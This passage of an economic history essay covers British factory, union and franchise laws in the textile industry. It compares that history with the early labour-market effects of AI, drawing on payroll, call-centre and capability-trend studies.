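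The 1844 Act lowered the minimum working age as a concession to employers, but it also made young children part-time workers, known as half-timers. No Act limited men's hours, but most mills could not run without women and young people, so when they went home the men usually did too. Some owners got round the 1847 Act by working women and young people in relays, so that the engine could run for longer. After a court allowed this in 1850, Parliament set the times of day between which women and young people could work, and in return gave owners an extra half-hour a day.

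The law caused this reduction in hours. Pay had been rising since the 1830s, but the working day stayed at twelve hours until Parliament shortened it, on dates it had set and against the wishes of most mill owners. The slump of 1847 made the change easier because many mills were already working short time.

In 1837 Senior warned that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so even a slightly shorter day could ruin the industry. In 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day at his Preston mill from twelve hours to eleven. Factory inspectors reported that the mill got as much work done as before and that its piece-workers earned as much. This was one mill with a willing owner, but the number of power looms in Britain also kept growing fast in the 1850s, contrary to what Senior's calculation implied.

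### Why fewer children worked in the mills

Historians disagree much more about the law's effect on child labour. In 1980 the economist Clark Nardinelli argued that machines and rising incomes had caused most of the decline credited to the law. Better machines broke fewer threads and so needed fewer children to mend them, and parents with higher wages could keep their children at home. The factory inspectors' figures show that the number of children under thirteen in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, or from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent of the workforce. An effective law would also produce such a fall, but Nardinelli thought that the decline had begun decades before the 1833 law.

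Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, agrees on the timing and gives another reason. The first mills hired children because adults new to factory work were not very good at it. As these children grew up, employers could hire adults with mill experience.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) compares the 1851 census with the certificates of age and school registers that two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, kept for their half-timers. The census missed the factory work of about a third of these children. Correcting for this in cotton alone, the paper estimates that 58,000 children aged 8 to 12 worked in textiles in England and Wales in 1851, more than the inspectors had found in 1835.

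This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the inspectors' figures, but the two numbers measure slightly different things. The inspectors counted children in factories, while the census recorded occupations and so would include children who wound bobbins at home for a weaving parent.

The records of individual mills are better evidence on machines. Quarry Bank was a modern mill in 1851, and 36 of its 406 workers were half-timers. None of them worked in throstle spinning, an improved form of Arkwright's method, where better machines had made child thread-menders unnecessary. Sixteen wound yarn, eleven worked with the mules and nine worked in carding. The machines had removed children from one room, while the mill's growth made work for them in others. Half-timers were also cheap, at 1s 3d a week, half the starting pay of a full-time worker.

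At the Strutt mills, children made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce in 1838 and 22 per cent in 1841, so the 1833 Act had not driven them out. According to You and Tertzakian, neither new machines nor the early Acts reduced child labour quickly. Their table, however, shows a sharp fall to 11.5 per cent by March 1844. Parliament had not yet passed the 1844 Act, so its half-time rules cannot explain the fall. The number of children then stayed roughly level until 1860 and fell afterwards.

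Nardinelli argues that child labour was a sensible choice by families. Jane Humphries, in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), doubts that his model of free individual decisions fits families who sent young children into factories. Tuttle notes in a survey of child labour that Ivy Pinchbeck, a historian writing in 1930, thought conditions had been just as bad in the cottage trades. Both points can be true, since families living on a weaver's income in 1835 had very little freedom to choose.

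The law's effect on children's hours is clearer than its effect on how many children worked. A ten-year-old at Quarry Bank in 1851 spent six and a half hours a day at work and three at school, and the school registers exist because the law required them. Children stopped working in mills only after Parliament repeatedly raised the minimum age and made schooling compulsory in 1880. The half-time system lasted until after the First World War.

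### Fences around the machinery

Laws requiring mill owners to fence their machinery spread a safeguard that had already been invented. Steam engines drove the machines in a mill through long iron shafts and belts. If a loose sleeve or apron caught on a turning shaft, it could drag the wearer round and kill her in seconds. A wooden or metal casing, which any competent carpenter could make, prevented this. Owners had known about casings for years, but many did not fit them because the courts gave injured workers little hope of damages.

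The 1844 Act required owners to fence the main driving machinery. It also barred children, young people and women from cleaning that machinery while it was moving. An owner whose unfenced machinery injured someone faced a fine of £10 to £100, which the Home Secretary could give to the victim.

For ten years the inspectors tolerated unfenced shafts more than seven feet above the floor. In 1854 they began to insist on fencing all of them, and mill owners formed a national association in 1855 to resist. Charles Dickens's magazine, *Household Words*, attacked it as an association for mangling workers. In 1856 Parliament gave the owners much of what they wanted by requiring fences only where women, children or young people were likely to touch the shaft.

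The number of reported accidents is a poor test of whether the Act worked, because inspectors also made owners report more of them. The owners' resistance is better evidence that it did, since they would not have paid to fight the rule if they had planned to fence their shafts anyway. Rising incomes do not explain the change either, because even better-paid workers could not fence shafts they did not own.

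### Unions and the wage lists

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 allowed magistrates to jail workers for joining together to raise pay. The ban weakened unions but did not prevent them, and cotton spinners organised large strikes in Manchester in 1810 and 1818. The MP Joseph Hume persuaded Parliament to repeal the Acts in 1824. After a wave of strikes, an Act of 1825 brought back penalties for intimidation and obstruction but left workers free to combine over pay and hours.

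Legal unions did nothing for the handloom weavers, whose pay kept falling. The weavers worked in scattered cottages, and the mills needed them less and less, so they had little bargaining power, as Acemoglu and Johnson's account predicts.

The mule spinners were in a stronger position because they were skilled men working together, and one strike could stop a mill. In the mid-1820s employers asked Richard Roberts, the engineer who had improved the power loom, for a mule that would run without skilled spinners. He patented one, known as the self-acting mule, in 1825 and a better version in 1830. The spinners' power had steered invention towards replacing them. But William Lazonick, an economist who studied the trade in 1979, pointed out that the men kept their jobs. Somebody still had to look after the machine and supervise the piecers, the assistants who mended broken threads, and employers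 found it convenient to leave both tasks to one experienced man, now called a minder.

By the middle of the century, unions and employers were agreeing on wage lists. Blackburn's weavers had a standard list from 1853, and other towns drew up their own spinning and weaving lists. The two sides had to decide what would happen to piece rates when machines improved.

Under the wage list that Oldham agreed in the 1870s, the minder received about half the gain if his mules ran faster than a standard speed. For example, if he earned 40 shillings a week for 1,000 pounds of yarn at the standard speed and his employer sped up the mules by 10 per cent, he would make about 1,100 pounds and earn about 42 shillings.

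| | Yarn per week | Minder's pay | Pay per pound of yarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed | 1,000 lb | 40s | 0.48d |
| Faster, with weekly pay unchanged | 1,100 lb | 40s | 0.44d |
| Faster, with the gain shared equally | 1,100 lb | 42s | 0.46d |
| Faster, with the old price per pound | 1,100 lb | 44s | 0.48d |

With equal shares, the minder earns 5 per cent more and the mill pays about 4.5 per cent less in wages for each pound of yarn. The mill gains even in the last row, because it can spread the cost of its building and engine over more yarn. If all its rivals speed up their mules too, competition will lower the price of yarn and pass the employers' share to buyers.

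Without a list, a minder had good reason to work slowly, because an employer who saw him earning more might cut the piece rate. The economic historian Michael Huberman argued in 1996 that lists solved this problem for both sides by making it hard for any one employer to go back on his word. This helps explain why many mill owners accepted them. Lists also stopped rivals from undercutting, which the forty-five manufacturers of Bolton had hoped Parliament would do for handloom weaving.

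Lists still depended on union strength. In 1853 Preston's weavers and spinners tried to win back a 10 per cent cut from the previous decade. The employers locked them out, and after some seven months the workers returned on the employers' terms. Blackburn, about ten miles away, kept its list. Comparing the two towns doesn't isolate the effect of unions, because unions were strongest where trade was good, and good trade also raises pay.

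Real pay in the cotton mills rose faster after 1850, as the lists spread, but most other workers' pay also rose in those decades, so the timing does not settle whether the lists raised wages. Their effect is clearest in women's pay. A woman weaver in Lancashire received the same price for a piece of cloth as a man, when women in most trades earned about half what men did. Competition for workers had not produced equal rates elsewhere. Women weavers still tended to earn less in a week than men, because many minded fewer looms. Piecers did much worse than weavers. The minder paid them out of his own earnings, so he had every reason to work them hard and pay them little.

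Most of these lists came before 1871, when Parliament gave unions secure legal status. Parliament also allowed peaceful picketing in 1875. By then the cotton unions had been making agreements with employers for about twenty years, so the law confirmed and protected a practice that strikes and employers' interests had already established.

### Who had the vote

The Reform Act of 1832 took seats from decayed boroughs and gave MPs to towns such as Manchester, Bolton and Oldham. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, estimate that the Act raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent to 4–6 per cent of the English population. In the towns the vote went to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, which excluded nearly all weavers.

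Machine-breakers may have helped to bring this reform about. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, the Swing riots spread across the countryside around most parliamentary boroughs. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and found that pro-reform candidates gained more seats where there had been more riots. The riots can explain about half of the national swing to reform between the two elections. The number of riots near a constituency does not predict its 1830 result, which suggests that the riots were not simply concentrated in places that already favoured reform.

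Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines an earlier stage, the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced MPs more than violence did. Riots in towns had some influence and rural riots had none. The two studies' findings are compatible, since most MPs lived outside the places they represented, while the voters lived near the rural riots.

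The reformed Parliament did little for textile workers who had lost their trade. In its first three years it passed the 1833 Factory Act and the new Poor Law, and rejected Maxwell's bill to regulate weavers' wages. Some of the new industrial seats elected MPs who sympathized with the weavers, including Fielden in Oldham and Joseph Brotherton in Salford. Brotherton voted for the bill despite doubts about regulating wages. But Manchester's voters, who had to occupy property worth £10 a year, were more likely to employ weavers than to be weavers.

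In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to most male householders in the towns, roughly doubling the electorate, and in 1884 it extended the same terms to the counties. The union laws of 1871 and 1875 came after the 1867 reform, as did an 1874 Act that cut the textile working week to 56½ hours. Politicians of both parties now had reason to court the unions, so the wider vote deserves some credit for those laws. It deserves much less credit for pay. Most power-loom weavers were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

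### Wage boards in 1909

In 1835 Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that a minimum wage was an act of tyranny. Winston Churchill, who held the same office in 1909, introduced one through the Trade Boards Act. The Act set up boards of employers, workers and independent members to fix minimum rates in four badly paid trades: ready-made tailoring, making paper boxes, making chains by hand, and finishing machine-made lace. About 200,000 people worked in these trades, most of them women.

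The Act left out cotton mills, where the unions' lists already set the rates. It covered workers in much the same position as the old hand spinners, such as the women who finished lace in Nottingham. Many of these women worked at home, by the piece, for a middlewoman who brought them the material, and a union had little chance of organising them.

The economic historian R. H. Tawney studied the boards for chain-making and tailoring soon afterwards and found that they had raised the pay of the worst-paid workers without the heavy job losses critics had predicted. His evidence covers only the first few years, in two trades that were not then losing their work to a machine. A board for cotton handloom weaving would have had a much harder task in 1835, and by 1909 hardly anyone was left in that trade to protect.

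## How far the textile case applies to artificial intelligence

ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, came out in November 2022. It and its rivals are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer customers' questions, draft reports and write computer code. Some economists and historians have studied the nineteenth century to learn what this kind of artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, and they have drawn different lessons.

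Acemoglu and Johnson treat the handloom weavers as a warning about AI. They think AI will raise pay only if it creates new tasks or more demand in related work, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. If employers use it mainly to automate, it could replace many people and make other jobs worse, for instance by letting managers watch staff more closely. A more recent precedent is automation since 1980, which, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected.

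Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the best parallel because nothing since has displaced workers on the same scale. Its machines replaced the manual work of weavers and spinners, and AI developers hope to replace the mental work of spotting patterns and making routine decisions. Schneider and Vipond think the early digital technologies that followed 1970 mostly helped people do their work, so a forecast based on those decades could miss a much larger change. Much of the evidence for the scale of the earlier losses comes from Schneider's research on hand spinners. If he is right, machines have caused large and lasting unemployment at least once.

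Mokyr and colleagues were more hopeful in 2015, before large language models existed, because new products had always created new industries. More recent optimists cite the Victorian bootmakers, whose trade kept nearly all its jobs through sixty years of mechanisation. The newsletter Platypus Economics points out that people can easily picture the jobs a machine will destroy, but not the jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Vipond, who researched the bootmakers, told the newsletter that the pace of change mattered a great deal. If AI moves much faster than the sewing machine did, older workers may not be able to stay in their trades until they retire.

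### How fast AI could take over work

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

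A doubling every 3.6 months in the length of task AI can finish is a tenfold increase each year, while the power loom of 1802 took about twenty years to double its speed. The two measures are not really comparable, because a loom that runs twice as fast makes twice as much cloth, but an office does not necessarily need half as many people when its AI can finish a two-day task instead of a one-day task.

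METR's new tasks also have answers that testers can check, unlike much paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His criticism applies to extending METR's trend to ordinary work, not to METR's own test results.

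Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Models improve every few months, so results like that may soon be out of date, which makes their argument about organisations the stronger one.

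The history of the power loom partly supports them. Cartwright started work on his loom in 1784, but in 1820 power looms still wove only a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth. Their share then rose to 95 per cent in twenty-five years. The early delay came partly from the slowness of the looms and partly from the cost of building mills to house them. A firm that adopts AI can often run it on the computers it already has, and a better model can reach all its users within days. The firm still has to reorganise its work and decide what it trusts the model to do. AI will probably spread faster than the power loom did, but METR's chart doesn't show how fast.

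People already in a trade are in danger when the trade shrinks faster than they retire, as cotton handloom weaving did between 1835 and 1845, losing about 11 per cent of its workers a year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Losing half over five years would mean a decline of about 13 per cent a year, slightly faster than the weavers'. The number of dismissals might be smaller than the number of jobs lost, because people leave entry-level jobs anyway when they are promoted or move to another firm. Employers could cut many of these jobs by not refilling them, and the harm would then fall on people looking for their first job.

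### Whether the new work would go to people

Mokyr and colleagues attribute the nineteenth-century recovery partly to how little the early machines could do, which left people all the new work that needed reading, calculation or quick decisions. AI can do all of these to some degree, so a firm might now give a new kind of office work to a machine from the start. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because in both Mokyr's and Acemoglu's accounts, new tasks restore the demand for labour.

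*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) roughly estimates how much new tasks benefit workers. In its simulation, labour's share of national income falls while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation. Output ends up a little lower in the second case, because households that live on wages save less of their income. The simulation assumes the number of new tasks rather than predicting it.

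People could keep some work even if AI were better at everything. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) explains why with a model in which employers compare what people and machines cost as well as what they can do. Suppose a person costs £20 an hour and completes 100 units of any kind of work in that time. An AI system costs £30 an hour and completes 200 units of paperwork or 125 units of customer calls. Paperwork then costs 15 pence a unit with AI and 20 pence with a person, so the AI does it. Calls cost 24 pence a unit with AI and 20 pence with a person, so people answer them, although the AI is faster.

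If the price of the AI system falls to £20 an hour, a unit of calls costs 16 pence by machine, and people can keep the work only if they accept £16 an hour or less. If the system's price falls to £5 an hour, the limit falls to £4. Many handloom weavers likewise kept selling cloth in the 1820s and 1830s by accepting less and less for it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can eventually do any human task if it has enough computing power. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows. The paper changes one assumption to reflect Moravec's paradox, the observation that moving about and handling objects come easily to people but take far more computing than mathematics does. If physical work takes enough computing to automate,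 people go on doing it for a long time and keep a share of income.

The textile machines took over manual work and left people the work that needed reading and judgement, and in the second half of the nineteenth century many young people found such work in offices. If the 2025 paper is right, displaced workers might have to go the other way, from desk jobs to physical trades, which could be hard for a fifty-year-old accountant.

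Wages might also recover after a bad period. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can. In one of its simulations, wages collapse as the economy nears full automation, then rise with output once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. Allen explained Engels' pause in much the same way, and by his account British workers waited about forty years for investment to catch up. The simulated recovery also depends on some work remaining that only people can do.

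### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of AI and jobs, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. The study sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers of different ages in more and less exposed occupations, allowing for anything that affected a whole firm at once. In data up to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to others. In the August 2026 revision, with data to June 2026, the gap was 19 per cent.

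Much of this gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the least exposed. The gap is 19 per cent because 89 divided by 110 is 0.81.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy and no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and kept their existing staff. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates people's tasks, and pay changed little. So far this looks more like bootmaking, where young people stopped entering the craft, than handloom weaving, where pay collapsed first and most weavers stayed.

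The three economists describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Lambert and Schindler's study of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. They concluded that remote work explains the fall better than AI does, and other research has found that beginners cost more to train at a distance. Jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can do (the correlation was 0.7), so their effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found persists when they allow for remote work.

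In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared unemployment in summer 2026 with the four previous summers, using the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment statistics. They chose summers because graduates enter the job market in June. Unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

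They also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including this "sidelined" group raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the group had not grown significantly either. Former hand spinners with no employer within reach would have belonged in such a group, and an official unemployment count would have missed them.

The two American studies can both be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a junior programmer may take a job in a shop. This widens the gap in the payroll records but leaves the unemployment rate unchanged. She has lost an opportunity to a machine, but she is not technologically unemployed. A household survey also covers far fewer recent graduates than a payroll company's records do, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

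The evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Dismissals and departures have fallen too, and firms that use AI heavily employ no fewer people overall than other firms. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 110 economies, which found that postings in exposed occupations declined relative to others after ChatGPT came out, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

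There is less evidence about new kinds of work. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent (roughly 40 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent (roughly 75) said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it. Workers often do not know why they lost a job, and someone who was never hired has no lost job to report.

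*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that new jobs may take longer to appear than old ones take to disappear. The paper separates job changes in existing businesses from jobs in new ones, using 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998. It also finds that groups of new businesses still had about 80 per cent of their initial jobs five years later. If AI follows this pattern, today's figures reflect the jobs it destroys better than the jobs it will create. The same was true of cotton in 1790, and the village hand spinners never got the jobs that came later.

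### Call centres

Call centres offer a simpler test because they employ very large numbers of people to do work that AI can now partly do. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or declined while other office jobs have kept growing.

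Most people who leave these jobs do not gain by moving. In the middle-income countries, about one in nine of those who moved went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippine industry's figures look much better. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that contact centres and business process firms there added roughly 60,000 workers and reached 1.68 million. The number comes from a trade association (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026), which has an interest in reporting good news. The two sources also count different jobs, since Revelio Labs covers call centres worldwide and the association covers a broader industry in one country.

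The Philippines may also be gaining work that richer countries are losing, as Yorkshire's woollen trade gained work that the West Country lost. Fortune (2026) cites research that found a 17.5 per cent rise in exports on eBay after the site introduced automatic translation. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that AI could similarly make it easier to buy labour from abroad.

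But growth in the Philippines is slowing. The trade body for the whole outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The lower figure is below the 1.9 million people the industry employed in 2025. The trade body expects revenue to grow by 5.3 per cent in 2026 and employment by 3.6 per cent. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects a target that was always too ambitious.

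Much of AI's effect on employment depends on demand elasticity, or how much more people buy when prices fall. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI helped support staff solve 15 per cent more problems an hour, so clients would have to buy 15 per cent more support to keep the same number of people at work. A family in 1810 wanted far more cloth than it had, but few people want to ring their bank more often because the call costs the bank less. Cheaper support might still persuade some companies to offer more.

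The table compares the recent declines with the two nineteenth-century ones.

| Workers | Period | Fall in jobs | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton handloom weavers | 1835–45 | 68% | 11% |
| Bootmakers in the hand crafts | 1851–1911 | about 67% | 1.8% |
| Call-centre workers worldwide | 2023–26 | 5.3% | about 2% |
| Americans aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations | 2022–26 | 11% | about 3% |

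The fall in the last row mostly reflects fewer recruits, because people pass through that age group in four years. Both recent declines are much closer to the bootmakers' pace than to the weavers'. But the number of cotton handloom weavers fell by only 5 per cent between 1820 and 1832, and by 1845 it was three-quarters below its 1820 level. The call-centre data also show their steepest fall in the latest quarter.

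### What today's workers have that the weavers lacked

Most workers in rich countries can now vote, join a legal union and claim unemployment insurance. How much this helps depends on who bears the loss. Unemployment insurance is for people who have lost a job, so if firms shrink by hiring fewer beginners, the people they would have hired may not qualify. In the United States, eligibility generally depends on past earnings. Unions also bargain mainly for people already in work, and their strength varies widely. About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, compared with roughly two in three in Denmark.

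Voting gives workers less protection when their work comes from abroad. A call-centre worker in Cebu can vote in Philippine elections, but foreign companies decide whether to send her employer any work. American politicians are considering the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and Punongbayan thinks even the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines.

Philippine law also lets employers put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, suspending their work without formally dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that one American company, TTEC, has done this to at least 1,500 people. Workers on floating status are in much the same position as a handloom weaver whose merchant had no yarn to give out. Unions want a law they call the Magna Carta for BPO (business process outsourcing) Workers to close what they see as a loophole.

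### Remedies then and now

Wage insurance pays people who move to a lower-paid job part of the difference for a limited time. If a call-centre worker on £2,000 a month moves to a job at £1,600, a scheme that covers half the loss gives her £200 a month. This would suit the people in Revelio Labs' data, who often find other work but for less pay. The nearest nineteenth-century counterpart is the parish allowance that topped up weavers' earnings, which made it easier for merchants to cut their pay. Wage insurance has less of this problem because workers can receive it in a new trade and it ends on a fixed date. It does not help people who have never had a job.

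A booklet of 1780 proposed an automation tax, and the MP John Maxwell considered one before changing his mind. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a new case for such a tax, based on lost spending. Suppose twenty shops serve the same town, and each can save £10,000 a year by replacing one worker with AI. Each replaced worker spends less, which cuts the shops' combined profit by £15,000 a year. Her employer loses only £750 of this, so it gains by replacing her. But if all twenty shops do the same, each saves £10,000 and loses £15,000.

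A tax of £14,250 a job, equal to the harm done to the other shops, would stop them. The paper's basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that the machines' owners do not spend their gains on the same firms' products. Both assumptions make the trap worse, though later versions of the model relax them. Cotton is a poor precedent for this argument, because so much of the cloth was exported that mill owners had little reason to fear losing sales as weavers grew poorer. Ricardo's objection to restricting machines also applies to the tax, since a company that pays it on AI in one country can buy the same service from another.

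Bargaining rights are easier to judge because they were tried in the nineteenth century. The Oldham list gave mule spinners about half the gain when their machines ran faster, and a union of support staff who solve 15 per cent more problems with AI could ask for a similar share. But the spinners had bargaining power because the mills still needed them. A union has less where AI answers the calls by itself, as the handloom weavers did once power looms could do their work.

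Punongbayan wants firms to provide paid apprenticeships so that newcomers can still enter skilled work, because AI may take over the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn. The Gloucestershire weavers who campaigned over apprenticeship before 1809 wanted instead to limit who could enter their trade. Punongbayan also wants governments to judge training schemes by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more.

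Slowing AI down would help most if, as Vipond's comments suggest, speed is the main danger. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, slower automation brings workers significant gains but reduces the economy's output by a growing fraction. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. The Somerset rioters kept out the jenny for a decade, but nobody used that time to find them other work. Districts that kept a machine out for longer risked losing their trade to those that had it.

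A guaranteed income would go further than poor relief ever did, since it could replace a whole salary. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India what it would take for them to give up their jobs. Most would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That fifth was spread fairly evenly across income groups. People who valued their work for its own sake were the most likely to refuse.

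Jacobs, who works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the survey, concludes that a basic income may be necessary but may not be enough. Thompson similarly thought that wages alone did not capture the weavers' losses. But the survey asked people with jobs to imagine leaving them by choice, and a worker who has already lost a job might accept much less.
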